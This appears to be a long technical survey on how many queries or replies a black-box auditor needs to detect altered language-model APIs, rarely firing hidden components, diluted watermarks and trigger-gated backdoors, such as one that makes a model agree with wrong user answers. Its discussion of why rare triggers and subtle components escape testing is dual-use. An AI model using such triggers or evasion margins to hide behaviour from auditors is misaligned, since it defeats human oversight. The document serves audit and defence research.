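Each reply contributes a value between 0 and 1 to the average, so the number of replies needed to estimate it does not depend on how many replies are possible. For an error of at most 0.1 with 90% confidence, 150 replies are enough. A 50-token reply takes 50 queries to generate and another 50 to score under each of the two models, so each reply takes 150 queries and the whole test takes 22,500. The number of queries is of order L/d², where L is the reply length in tokens and d is the allowed error. Here L/d² is 5,000, which leaves out constant factors.

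An estimate of the distance also gives a tolerant test, because the tester can choose how large the distance must be to raise an alarm. Testing only whether the models are identical takes even fewer replies. When the distance is at least 0.1, at least 10% of reference replies must be less likely under Q than under P, so 29 replies have a 95% chance of including one. If the probabilities are exact, one such reply proves that the models differ.

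In the worst case, any method needs at least about L/d² queries to estimate the distance. Price and colleagues prove this by dividing the replies into many blocks. Each block has one hidden string after which the models can differ, and d(P, Q) is the share of blocks in which they do. A query reveals only a few bits, so finding one hidden string takes about L queries. Estimating the share of differing blocks to within d takes about 1/d² blocks, just as estimating a coin's bias to within d takes about 1/d² flips.

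**Next-token samples.** If each query returns only one sampled token, the tester has to estimate the probabilities by counting. Suppose 20 tokens are equally likely at each position. With 100,000 requests at the same position, the estimate of each token's probability has a typical relative error of 1.4%. Over 50 positions, the errors combine to about 10%, which is just accurate enough for d = 0.1.

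In general, each position needs about LK/d² queries, where K is the largest number of possible next tokens. There are L positions per reply and about 1/d² replies, so this simple approach takes about L²K/d⁴ queries, or 500 million here.

Price and colleagues reduce this to L²K/d², or 5 million, using multilevel Monte Carlo. The tester makes rough estimates for many replies, then corrects the average using more accurate estimates on progressively fewer replies. Each correction is the difference between a rough and a more accurate estimate for the same reply. These differences are usually small, so a few replies are enough to estimate their average well. The method also replaces max(0, 1 − Q/P) with |P − Q|/(P + Q), averaged over replies from both models, which makes the effect of counting errors easier to control.

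It is not known whether 5 million queries are necessary. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, the best lower bound is LK/d², or about 100,000 queries here, which is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of L. To prove the lower bound, Price and colleagues construct models that give an informative token at each position with probability only 1/L and an uninformative one otherwise. The tester therefore needs L queries on average to get one useful sample.

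The number of queries needed depends heavily on K, the number of tokens the model can choose from. Price and colleagues give Qwen's vocabulary as 151,643 tokens, but its developers recommend sampling only from the 20 most likely. If the model could choose any token in its vocabulary, the test would need on the order of 38 billion queries instead of 5 million.

If the returned probabilities are noisy, with a typical relative error of σ, the test needs about (L + L²σ²)/d² queries, apart from logarithmic factors. This matches the rate for exact probabilities at σ = 0 and, apart from negligible terms, the rate for samples at σ² = K. For 50 tokens, an error of 10% raises the number of queries only from roughly 5,000 to 7,500, and Price and colleagues measured errors below 2% on the engines in their case study. The result assumes that the noisy probabilities average out to the true ones and that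 repeated requests are independent.

The table compares these rates for K = 20 and d = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms. The first row is for testing equality when P is known and all replies are equally likely, and the other rows are for estimating the distance.

| What the tester gets | Order of the cost | L = 50 | L = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole replies | K^(L/2)/d² | 3 × 10³⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁶⁴ |
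| Next-token samples | L²K/d² | 5 million | 125 million |
| Probabilities with a 10% error | (L + L²σ²)/d² | 7,500 | 87,500 |
| Exact probabilities | L/d² | 5,000 | 25,000 |

These query counts are for a single prompt and assume that the service lets the tester write the beginning of the reply. The number of queries also rises steeply for rarely active components. With w = 0.01, the distance is at most 0.01, and at that accuracy the count in the last row becomes 500,000 for L = 50.

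### Assumptions about structure

Assumptions about how tokens depend on each other can reduce the number of samples a test needs, even when the tester sees only whole replies. A Bayesian network is a distribution in which each variable depends directly on a limited set of others, called its parents. *Testing Bayesian Networks* (Canonne, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2016) shows that testing such distributions can take fewer samples than there are variables, in a wide range of settings. According to *Independence Testing for Bounded Degree Bayesian Network* (Bhattacharyya, 2022), even learning the whole distribution of L binary variables with at most two parents each takes only about 4L/d² samples. For 50 variables and d = 0.1, that is 20,000.

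But the suspect model must also have this structure, which an auditor cannot assume. The last token from the hidden table depends on all 19 tokens before it, so a test that assumed two parents per token could miss the table entirely.

Automata offer weaker help when replies have no fixed length. The number of possible replies is then infinite, so √n gives no usable sample size. *Identity Testing for Stochastic Languages* (Agarwal, Singh and Thakkar, 2025) assumes that the reference comes from a weighted automaton, a machine that moves between a finite number of states and gives each move a weight. The suspect can have any distribution. Long strings become exponentially rare in such a reference, and the tester can calculate a cut-off length from the automaton's description.

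Suppose the reference writes random binary tokens and stops after each one with 10% probability. To test at d = 0.1, the method uses the shortest length limit that the reference exceeds less than 6.7% of the time, which is 26 tokens. It then discards the suspect's longer replies and runs a tolerant test on the rest. About k = 2²⁷ strings, or 134 million, fit within the limit, so the sample size is on the order of √k/d² + k/log k, or about 8 million.

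Knowing the automaton therefore makes the problem finite, but the number of samples needed still grows exponentially with the cut-off length. If the reference stopped with a probability of 2% instead, the cut-off would be 135 tokens and k would be 2¹³⁶. Agarwal, Singh and Thakkar limit the method to small alphabets and length distributions that fall off rapidly.

Their stated guarantee is also too strong. They state that the test accepts whenever the distance is below a threshold and rejects whenever it is above, but no finite number of samples can separate distances that are arbitrarily close together. The steps of the method support the weaker claim that the test accepts when the distance is below d/3 and rejects when it is above 5d/3.

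Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, try to bring this test closer to language models. They convert a simplified one-layer transformer (the type of network behind most language models) into an automaton that approximates it. The conversion fills a table with a row and a column for every string up to the cut-off length. With Llama 3's vocabulary, there are 16 billion strings of just two tokens, and the researchers say this exponential growth kept them from trying the method on real transformers.

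### Why 250 replies can still reveal a change

These rates seem to conflict with the experiments of Gao and colleagues, who detected many altered models with 250 replies of up to 50 tokens. Ignoring constants, a test with 250 samples is guaranteed to detect every model at a distance of 0.5 from the reference only if there are at most about 3,900 possible replies. At a distance of 0.1, the limit is six possible replies.

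These results are consistent because the lower bounds concern the hardest difference to detect. Any test with too few samples misses some model at distance d, but it may easily detect others. Quantization, fine-tuning and model swaps usually shift the frequencies of many tokens, which is what position matching measures. If a change affects a simple yes/no feature, such as whether the reply has more than 100 words, the tester in effect has only two outcomes to compare. Detecting a gap of 0.1 in how often that feature occurs then takes a few hundred replies, however long they are.

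Position matching would miss the hidden table, because each token is still 0 or 1 about equally often. A watermark that picks tokens with a secret key can work similarly. If a test on 250 replies finds no difference, the tester can rule out only the kinds of change for which the test's power has been measured.

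## How can a rarely active added component be detected?

Suppose an added component C produces one reply in a thousand, at random and regardless of the prompt, so that Q = 0.999P + 0.001C. A sample of a few hundred replies may include none from C. Even in a much larger sample, the tester has to distinguish C's replies from unusual replies from P. The number of replies needed depends mainly on how often P produces the same replies as C.

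### The minimum number of replies

If C wrote none of the N replies, the tester has a sample from P. This happens with probability (1 − w)^N, and the test then raises an alarm only as often as it does for an unaltered model. Therefore

power ≤ 1 − (1 − w)^N × (1 − false-alarm rate)

With w = 0.001 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the power is at most 14% with 100 replies and 42% with 500. Reaching 80% requires at least 1,558 replies. In general, no test can reliably detect C with far fewer than 1/w replies, even if the tester knows exactly what C does.

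The limit applies to tests that only sample replies from Q. If Q is a single model that returns exact probabilities, one reply can still reveal the change, unless numerical noise hides it. If the provider instead sends one request in a thousand to a different model, the other 999 return P's probabilities, so the limit applies again.

The tester can almost reach the minimum if C always produces something that P never does, such as a certain string, and the tester can recognise it. Seeing it once then proves that C is present. The chance of seeing it at least once in N replies is 1 − 0.999^N, which reaches 80% at 1,609 replies.

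### When the reference model sometimes does the same

Now suppose that C always recommends a certain product, and that P recommends it in 1% of replies. The rate under Q is 0.999 × 1% + 0.1% = 1.099%, so the tester has to detect a rise of 0.099 percentage points.

The number of recommendations in N replies varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.0995√N under P and 0.1043√N under Q. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the tester sets the alarm 1.645 standard deviations above the average for P. For 80% power, the average for Q has to be 0.842 standard deviations above the alarm level. This gives

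0.00099N = 1.645 × 0.0995√N + 0.842 × 0.1043√N

so √N is about 254 and N is about 64,000. That is 40 times as many replies as when P never makes the recommendation.

The next table gives the number of replies needed for other rates of the feature under P, with the same false-alarm rate and power, when C shows the feature every time.

| Rate of the feature under P | w = 0.1% | w = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
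| 0 | 1,600 | 16,000 |
| 0.01% | 2,700 | 91,000 |
| 0.1% | 9,100 | 640,000 |
| 1% | 64,000 | 6.3 million |
| 10% | 690,000 | 69 million |

A component that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many replies to detect in the top row and a hundred times as many in the bottom row. The number of replies needed goes from order 1/w to order 1/w² as C's replies overlap more with P's.

Jamieson, Haas and Recht (2016), in *On the Detection of Mixture Distributions*, prove a lower bound that covers both cases. They consider tests that keep sampling until they detect the component, and that have a probability of at most δ of ever stopping on an unaltered model. If P, C and w are all known, the average number of replies is at least the larger of

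(1 − δ)/w and log(1/δ) / (w² × χ²(C, P))

where χ²(C, P) is the sum over all replies y of (C(y) − P(y))²/P(y). This quantity is large if C often gives replies that are rare under P. If the tester looks only at a feature that C always shows and P shows with probability a, it equals 1/a − 1. With δ = 5%, the second expression becomes the larger one once a exceeds about a third of w.

The tester can therefore detect C with fewer replies by counting a more specific behaviour, even if C produces it less often. Suppose half of C's recommendations include a particular link, which appears in 0.01% of P's replies. Detecting C by counting the link takes about 7,100 replies, compared with 64,000 by counting recommendations.

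### Higher criticism

A tester who doesn't know what C does can't choose a feature to count, but can score how surprising each reply is under P and rank that score against the scores of reference replies, as in the rank test of Zhu and colleagues. The reply's p-value is the share of reference replies that score at least as high. If C's replies are surprising under P, small p-values will be slightly more common than they would be without C.

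The statistician John Tukey discussed this kind of problem in lecture notes from 1976. He described a young psychologist who runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey proposed measuring how many standard deviations the number of significant results is above this expectation, and called this higher criticism.

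Tukey's version uses a single cut-off of 5%. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, try a whole range of cut-offs and take the largest result:

HC = the maximum over i of √N × (i/N − p₍ᵢ₎) / √(p₍ᵢ₎ × (1 − p₍ᵢ₎))

where p₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest p-value. The maximum runs over a chosen fraction of the p-values, starting with the smallest. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 replies have p-values of at most 0.05, and 20 of those have p-values of at most 0.01. The excess at 0.05 is √1,000 × 0.01/√(0.05 × 0.95) = 1.5 standard deviations. At 0.01, where chance would produce 10 replies, it is 3.2, so HC is at least 3.2.

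The choice of cut-off matters, as an example with a million replies shows. Each reply has a score that follows a standard normal distribution under P. C produced 250 of the replies, and their scores are 2.5 standard deviations higher on average.

| Cut-off score | Unaltered replies above it | C's replies above it | Excess in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 6,210 | 125 | 1.6 |
| 3.5 | 233 | 40 | 2.6 |
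| 4.5 | 3.4 | 5.7 | 3.1 |
| 5.5 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 2.5 |

At a score of 2.5, where C's scores are centred, the unaltered replies greatly outnumber C's. At higher scores, both kinds become rarer, but the unaltered replies do so much faster. Few replies of either kind score above 5.5.

A test that uses only the highest score ignores most of this evidence. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the highest of a million scores must exceed about 5.3, which happens 48% of the time in this example. A test that raises an alarm when at least ten replies score above 4.4 has the same false-alarm rate and 80% power. The average score is even less useful, because C raises it by only 0.6 of its standard deviation.

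The tester doesn't know in advance that 4.4 is a good cut-off. Higher criticism searches many cut-offs to find one from the data. This search produces more high values by chance, so the alarm threshold has to be higher than for one fixed cut-off. *API-TAIL*'s audit also counts replies that are far too surprising, but with a cut-off chosen beforehand.

HC for an unaltered model approaches √(2 log log N) as N grows, which is 2.3 for a million replies. This value is a poor alarm threshold in practice, because the convergence is very slow and a single tiny p-value can produce a large HC. Testers therefore usually simulate the threshold, and often leave out the smallest p-values or change the formula to limit their influence.

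Higher criticism also needs many reference replies. With 100 of them per prompt, as in the rank test, a p-value based on one prompt can't be meaningfully smaller than about 1%. A score above 4.4 has a p-value of about 5 in a million. To see even 25 such scores, the tester would need about 4.6 million reference replies, unless a formula gives the shape of the tail.

### The detection boundary

Donoho and Jin calculate how large the shift in scores must be for detection to be possible at all. They let w = N^(−β), with β between ½ and 1, and write the shift as √(2r log N) standard deviations. The boundary is

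r = β − ½ for β up to ¾

r = (1 − √(1 − β))² for β above ¾

If r is above the boundary, the probabilities of a false alarm and of a miss can both approach zero as N grows. If r is below it, no test does better than guessing in the limit. The likelihood ratio test works everywhere above the boundary, but the tester has to know w and the shift. Higher criticism works in the same region even if the tester knows neither.

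The ends of the range of β correspond to the two sample sizes from earlier. At β = 1, N equals 1/w, so the sample contains about one reply from C. At β = ½, N equals 1/w², which is enough for a simple average to start detecting a fixed shift. Higher criticism is most useful between these two values.

For a million replies, the formulas give these shifts, in standard deviations:

| Replies written by C | Higher criticism | Highest score only |
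|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 250 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 32 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The advantage over using the highest score alone disappears when C wrote about 32 replies or fewer. Even so, a shift of only 2.6 is enough, in principle, to make 32 replies among a million detectable. Typically none of them would stand out, because about 4,300 unaltered replies score higher than an average reply from C.

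But this result describes what happens as N grows without limit, and a million is too small for it to be accurate. With 32 replies shifted by 2.6, even the best single cut-off has only about 15% power at a 5% false-alarm rate. Reaching 80% power takes a shift of about 3.6. Testers can use the boundary to identify cases where detection is impossible in the limit, but they need simulation to work out real sample sizes.

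### Other distributions of scores

Real scores need not follow a normal distribution, and C's replies need not all be shifted by the same amount. Cai and Wu (2018), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, derive the boundary for much more general pairs of distributions. Their calculation uses the squared Hellinger distance:

H²(P, Q) = the sum over all replies y of (√P(y) − √Q(y))²

Detection is reliable when N is much larger than 1/H² and impossible when N is much smaller. This rule reproduces both earlier cases. The value of 1/H² is about 1,000 when w = 0.001 and C's replies never overlap with P's, and about 42,000 for the product that P recommends 1% of the time.

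Cai and Wu find that when the shift varies from reply to reply, the largest shifts determine the boundary. Extra spread in C's scores also makes detection easier. Raising their variance from 1 to 1.5 lowers the boundary for 250 replies in a million from 1.7 to 1.2. Cai and Wu prove that higher criticism still reaches the boundary under mild conditions.

Heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme scores are much more common, are an exception. *Detection of Sparse Mixtures* (Arias-Castro and Ying, 2018) shows that higher criticism misses changes in them that another test can find. Suppose a million scores follow the Cauchy distribution, which is heavy-tailed, and C adds 100 to 32 of them. About 3,200 unaltered replies score above 99. That number typically varies by 57, so the 24 or so replies from C in the same range make no visible difference. Between 99 and 101, there are only about 64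 unaltered replies, typically varying by 8, and about 16 replies from C, which is twice that variation.

A scan statistic looks for such clusters. For every pair of limits s and t, it compares the number of scores between them with the expected number:

scan = the maximum over s and t of (observed − expected) / √(expected × (1 − F) + 1)

where F is the probability under P of a score between s and t, and the expected number is N × F. Higher criticism uses only intervals without an upper limit, so it also counts all the unaltered replies further out. For 32 altered replies in a million, the theory gives a boundary of order 32 for the scan and 1,000 for higher criticism, in units of the Cauchy distribution's scale.

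Arias-Castro and Ying also compared the tests in simulations with 30,000 scores, repeating each setting 200 times. The scan tests were more powerful when the tails were heavy, and higher criticism was more powerful when they were lighter. The shift had to be larger than the theory predicts to be detected. Checking every pair of scores is slow, since 30,000 scores form about 450 million pairs.

A scan could also help if C always sends the same message. C's replies to a given prompt would all have the same score, and a scan could detect this cluster even if the score were ordinary. Higher criticism would detect it only if the score were unusually high.

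Like the rank test, all these methods can miss a change that leaves the distribution of scores the same. To avoid this, the tester can apply higher criticism to the ratio C(y)/P(y) instead of an arbitrary score, a method Kotekal (2021) examines in *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection*. The tester doesn't need to know w but must know C or have a list of candidates for it.

### Unknown parameters

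So far, the tester has known the distribution of scores under P. Jamieson and colleagues study the case where the scores follow a normal distribution with an unknown mean. In the altered model, a share w of the scores is higher by Δ standard deviations.

If the tester knows the original average, w and Δ, on the order of 1/(w²Δ²) replies are enough when Δ is small. If the tester knows none of the three, at least on the order of 1/(w²Δ⁴) replies are needed. With w = 0.01 and Δ = 0.1, ignoring constants, the number rises from 1 million to 100 million.

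The increase happens because a higher average could come from either the added component or a slightly different original average, so the tester has to rely on the spread of the scores instead. The mixture raises their variance by about wΔ², while the variance measured from N replies varies by chance by an amount of order 1/√N. Detecting the rise therefore takes about 1/(w²Δ⁴) replies.

When C's scores are far from P's, not knowing the parameters adds little to the number of replies needed, and about 1/w can still be enough. An auditor who is unsure of the reference model may therefore still find a rare component if it is blatant, but is much less likely to find one that is subtle.

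### Sampling the same source repeatedly

Jamieson and colleagues illustrate their main problem with a bag of coins in which a small share w are biased towards heads. The player has to find one biased coin, and can flip each coin as many times as they like before drawing another.

The best strategies drop unpromising coins early. In one version, the player adds up how far the flips exceed a reference value, discards the coin if the total falls too low, and declares it biased if the total rises high enough. This reduces the dependence on w from 1/w² to 1/w.

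An auditor could use this approach if a provider assigned the component to whole accounts. Suppose one account in 1,000 always gets a substitute model that answers "yes" to a certain question 60% of the time, while the real model does so 50% of the time. An auditor who asked the question once per account would need about 155 million answers for 80% power at a 5% false-alarm rate. A result by Chandrasekaran and Karp, reported by Jamieson and colleagues, guarantees that an adaptive strategy can find an affected account with 95% confidence after at most 1.6 million questions on average.

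That strategy requires knowing w and both rates. Jamieson and colleagues give another that works without knowing any of these, by trying successive guesses for w and the gap between the rates. This increases the number of flips only by logarithmic factors.

If the component fires independently for each reply, these savings disappear, because the tester cannot draw repeated samples while it is active. Prefix queries can restore some of the savings if Q is a single model. After a beginning that is 100 times as likely under C as under P, C's share of the continuations rises from 0.1% to about 9%, and the tester can sample many continuations of that beginning. If the provider instead chooses between two separate models for every request, C's share stays at 0.1%.

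### Watermarks diluted by editing

Researchers have applied higher criticism to language-model text mainly to detect watermarks after someone has edited the text. Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits*, treat the edited text as a mixture of tokens that still carry the watermark and tokens that behave like ordinary text.

The Gumbel-max watermark uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to assign each possible next token w a number U_w between 0 and 1. The model then picks the token with the largest value of log(U_w)/P_w, where P_w is the token's probability. Averaged over keys, this leaves the probabilities unchanged, but the chosen tokens tend to have high numbers. If two tokens are equally likely, the chosen one has an average number of 2/3, compared with 1/2 without the watermark. If one token is nearly certain,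 the model picks it whatever its number is, so that choice provides almost no evidence of the watermark.

A verifier with the key recalculates the number U for each token in the text and uses 1 − U as that token's p-value. Without a watermark, these p-values are uniform, so the verifier knows the reference distribution exactly and doesn't need the language model. An edit also disrupts the numbers for the next few tokens, because each number depends on the text before its token.

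Standard detectors add up a score for every token. Li and colleagues tested them on 400-token passages from OPT-1.3B, a small Meta model. At a 1% false-alarm rate, replacing 5% of the tokens at random with synonyms reduced the detectors' power from 87.8% to 64.7%. Targeting the 5% of tokens with the strongest signal reduced it to 30.2%.

Li and colleagues propose a family of tests called Tr-GoF, which includes a version of higher criticism as a special case. The tests compare the observed p-values with a uniform distribution at many cut-offs and can leave out the smallest p-values for stability. For a text of n tokens, let n^(−p) be the share that still carries the watermark, and let n^(−q) be the probability that the model doesn't choose its most likely token. As n grows without limit, Tr-GoF succeeds if q + 2p is below 1, and no test works if it is above 1. Tests that add up scores succeed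 only if q + p is below ½.

As a rough estimate that ignores constants, Tr-GoF could detect the watermark in a 400-token text if more than about 17% of the tokens still carried it, while a sum-based test would need about 55%. This assumes that the most likely token has a probability of 91% at each position. The difference shrinks if the model's choices are less predictable.

*Debiasing Watermarks for Large Language Models via Maximal Coupling* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2024) analyses a watermark that divides the vocabulary into a green and a red list at each step. The watermark also uses a secret number, which is uniform between 0 and 1 in ordinary text. For a green token in watermarked text, the number is uniform between 0 and G, the total probability of the green tokens. The watermark can therefore be detected from a shortage of numbers above G among green tokens.

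Here χ² is (1 − G)/G, so by the earlier rule, detection needs on the order of G/(w²(1 − G)) tokens, where w is the share of tokens that still carry the watermark. If w = n^(−p) and 1 − G = n^(−q), the boundary is again q + 2p = 1. Xie and colleagues write it as p + 2q = 1 in their introduction, apparently with the exponents swapped.

In the limit of many observations, higher criticism beats the sum here too. But the sum was more robust in simulations and in experiments with real models, especially for short texts. An auditor with a few hundred observations should therefore not assume that higher criticism is better.

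### Edited articles and hidden behaviours

*An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text* (Kashtan and Kipnis, 2023) addresses a problem closer to a model audit. The null hypothesis is that a language model wrote an entire article, and the alternative is that a few sentences came from another source.

Kashtan and Kipnis measure how surprising each sentence is to GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, using the average of −log₂(probability) per token. A sentence's p-value is the share of sentences of the same length from the original model that are at least as surprising. They can use GPT-2 instead of the original model because the test requires only a score that tends to differ between the two sources. They leave out sentences of about ten tokens or fewer, because the score is ineffective for them, and use only the first 50 tokens of very long sentences.

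Kashtan and Kipnis then combine the p-values with a form of higher criticism that considers only the smallest quarter and is less sensitive to a single tiny value. If the result is significant, the cut-off that produced the maximum also gives a list of suspect sentences. Some of these may not be foreign, because a significant result shows only that there are too many surprising sentences. For extensive edits, they suggest Fisher's method instead, because it is better at detecting many faint effects.

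The same procedure could work for an audit that tests whole replies instead of sentences. Sentences in the same article depend on each other, which can reduce the test's power, and independent replies would avoid this problem. A brief search found no study that uses higher criticism or a scan statistic to look for backdoors or other hidden behaviours in a language model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses further training instead, and the four backdoors its researchers built all respond to the content of the prompt. The power of higher criticism against a real component that fires at random is therefore still unmeasured.

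## How many prompts does it take to find a behaviour tied to a trigger?

Unlike a component that fires at random, a backdoor appears only when the prompt contains its trigger. A statistical test therefore can't detect it until the tester has sent such a prompt. The number of prompts needed depends on q, the share of test prompts that contain the trigger.

### Counting prompts

If the tester draws N prompts at random, the chance that none of them contains the trigger is (1 − q)^N, which is at most e^(−qN). To keep this chance below η, it is enough to send

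N = ln(1/η)/q prompts

For a 95% chance that at least one prompt contains the trigger, η is 0.05 and ln(1/η) is 3.0, so the tester needs about 3/q prompts. That is 3,000 prompts if one in a thousand contains the trigger, and 3 million if one in a million does. A 99% chance requires about 4.6/q prompts.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) presents this formula as the number of prompts that detection "requires", but the proof shows only that this many prompts are enough. The formula's result almost equals the true minimum when q is small. For q = 0.001, the formula gives 2,996 prompts and the true minimum is 2,995.

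The formula also gives an upper limit on how common triggers are when a test finds nothing. If 10,000 prompts produce nothing unusual, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 prompts of that kind contain a trigger. This holds only if the tester would have recognised the behaviour, and it does not apply to other kinds of prompt.

A well-chosen trigger can make q practically zero. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model trained to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with the user instead. Suppose a tester guessed that the trigger was a pair of words and tried random pairs from a list of 10,000 words. There are 100 million such pairs, so a 95% chance of success would take 300 million tries,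 or 95 million if the tester never repeated a pair.

The search takes fewer prompts if the model also reacts to other phrases. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that different trigger words also set off the behaviour in backdoored models, and that the position of the trigger hardly mattered. If 1,000 of the 100 million pairs worked, 300,000 random tries would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

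### New prompts or repeated ones

A tester learns nothing about a backdoor by sampling more replies to a prompt that lacks the trigger. Suppose the tester can send 100,000 requests and one prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger. The chance of including the trigger is 63% if every prompt is different, but only 1% if the tester sends 1,000 prompts 100 times each.

Trying new prompts is better than sampling more replies to the same prompt, even if the trigger is unreliable, as long as the behaviour is unmistakable. Suppose a fraction q of prompts contain the trigger, and a triggered prompt brings out the behaviour in only 10% of replies. With one reply per prompt, the chance of seeing the behaviour is 0.1q per request. With ten replies per prompt, it is q × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 0.65q per prompt, or an average of 0.065q per request, so the tester would need about 1.5 times as many requests.

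Repeating prompts helps when the unaltered model sometimes shows the same behaviour as the triggered one. Suppose again that P recommends a certain product in 1% of replies, and that one prompt in 1,000 contains a trigger that makes the model recommend it every time. The tester sends 3,000 different prompts once each and gets about 33 recommendations, about 30 of them without the trigger. Sending those 33 prompts again usually leaves only the three with the trigger, and a third round almost always removes any others. The whole test takes about 3,040 requests, with 95% power and a false-alarm rate of 0.3%. Detecting a component that makes the same recommendation at random in one reply in 1,000 took 64,000 replies for only 80% power, because repeats do not help in that case.

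This calculation assumes that P recommends the product equally often on every prompt. A real model would recommend it more often when users ask about such products, so the tester has to compare the tested model's replies to each suspicious prompt with reference replies to the same prompt.

If the trigger changes the replies only slightly, a single reply is weak evidence, so the tester needs several from each promising prompt. Malloy, Tang and Nowak (2012), in *The Sample Complexity of Search over Multiple Populations*, calculate how many replies such a search takes. Testing prompts for a trigger is like testing coins to find a biased one. Let q be the fraction of prompts that contain the trigger, and let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the ordinary replies from the triggered ones. When D is large, about 1/q replies are enough on average. When D is below 1, the search takes at least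 on the order of 1/(qD) replies.

Suppose the model answers "yes" to 40% of requests without the trigger and 60% with it, which makes D 0.08. For each prompt, the tester adds 1 for every "yes" and subtracts 1 for every "no". If the total falls below zero, the tester moves on to a new prompt, and if it reaches 25, the tester declares the prompt triggered. An untriggered prompt takes five replies on average. A triggered prompt avoids early rejection a third of the time, so with q = 0.001 the tester goes through about 3,000 prompts and 15,000 replies. The prompt declared triggered is in fact untriggered less than 5% of the time.

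A bound proved by Malloy and colleagues implies that a tester who collected the same number of replies to every prompt would need at least 96,000 replies in total for similar reliability. The saving from dropping ordinary prompts early grows with the logarithm of 1/q.

On an unaltered model, the search would continue until it produced a false alarm, so the tester has to set a limit. If the tester raises the threshold from 25 to 28 and gives up after 9,000 prompts, the test takes about 45,000 replies and has 95% power, with a false-alarm rate of about 3.5%.

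This rule requires the tester to know both rates. Malloy and colleagues also analyse a method for testers who know how replies score under P but not how much the trigger raises the scores. The tester takes one reply and drops the prompt if the score is in the lower half of what P would produce. The remaining prompts get two more replies, then three more, and so on, with a fresh comparison each time. Half of the remaining untriggered prompts drop out in every round, so each untriggered prompt needs four replies on average. Astronomers searching for extraterrestrial signals use a similar procedure, checking each frequency up to five times and moving on after the first weak reading.

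Both methods use nearly all their replies to find a triggered prompt rather than to confirm it. The tester doesn't need to know q precisely. An underestimate makes false discoveries less likely and barely changes the number of replies needed, but an overestimate makes false discoveries more likely.

### A lower bound for noisy triggers

Choosing prompts cleverly helps only if the replies give a hint of where to look. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, prove a lower bound for the case where the replies give no hint. Their preprint is about agents trained by reinforcement learning, but the argument applies equally to prompts.

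Suppose there are M candidate triggers. In an unaltered model, every candidate produces replies from the same distribution p₀. In an altered model, one candidate, equally likely to be any of the M, produces replies from p₁ instead. Let β be the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p₀ from p₁, which measures how much information a reply to the right candidate provides. Any test whose false-alarm rate and miss rate add up to at most 1/3 needs on the order of M/β queries, even if the tester chooses each one based on all earlier replies.

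The proof starts with a tester who takes n samples from an unaltered model:

1. The n samples are spread over M candidates, so the average candidate gets n/M of them. The replies can't steer the tester towards the right candidate, because an unaltered model has none.
2. If candidate i were the trigger, each sample from it would add β to the divergence between the unaltered and the altered model's replies. Samples from other candidates would add nothing.
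3. Averaged over all possible triggers, the divergence is therefore at most nβ/M.
4. Pinsker's inequality converts this into a total variation distance of at most √(nβ/(2M)). The false-alarm rate and the miss rate must add up to at least 1 minus this distance.

With M = 10,000 and β = 0.1, M/β is 100,000. For the two error rates to add up to 1/3, the distance must be at least 2/3, so n must be at least 89,000. A β of 0.1 is not a tiny effect, since it can correspond to a trigger that raises the share of yeses from 50% to 71%.

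Shihab and colleagues note that a simple scan of all candidates typically needs more prompts than this bound, by a factor that grows with log M. Dropping unpromising candidates early should avoid most of the extra prompts.

For blatant behaviours, the bound is too weak to be useful. In one video-game example, β is 3.6 and the bound for 10,000 candidates is 2,773 samples, but a tester who tries that many candidates has at most a 28% chance of including the right one. Simple counting gives a stronger bound, because with n samples and M candidates the power can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most n/M. The false-alarm and miss rates can therefore sum to 1/3 or less only if n is at least 6,667. For noise-free answers, Shihab and colleagues also prove that a tester needs at least 921 queries to identify the right one of 1,024 candidates with 90% probability.

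These bounds assume that testing one candidate reveals nothing about the others. Shihab and colleagues give an example where it does, in which an agent crosses an 8 × 8 grid of squares by one of the 3,432 shortest routes. A tester can identify the route with 14 queries by asking for the agent's move at each square and following it. A backdoored language model would be similarly easy to search if part of the trigger produced part of the effect, because the tester could build up the trigger word by word.

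### Triggers that are rare in tests and common in use

The harm a backdoor does depends on u, the share of prompts in real use that contain its trigger, which can be much larger than q, the share in testing. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow but whose owner lives in a snowy region. Similarly, abusive users could be far more common in a language model's real use than in a benchmark.

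Suppose a safe model never does harm, and an altered model does harm on every triggered prompt and behaves identically to the safe one otherwise. The true rate of harm is then either 0 or u. Srivastava proves that for any method of estimating it from N random test prompts, the average error for at least one of the two models is at least

(u/4) × (1 − q)^N

If u is 10% and q is one in a million, the error after 100,000 test prompts is at least 2.3 percentage points. Always guessing 5% would give an error of 5 points for either model, so the best possible lower bound is at most about twice this one.

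This result follows directly from the chance that all N prompts miss the trigger, in which case the two models produce the same data. It doesn't apply if the auditor can test the model on prompts from real use. If 10% of those prompts contain the trigger (u = 10%), a random sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including it.

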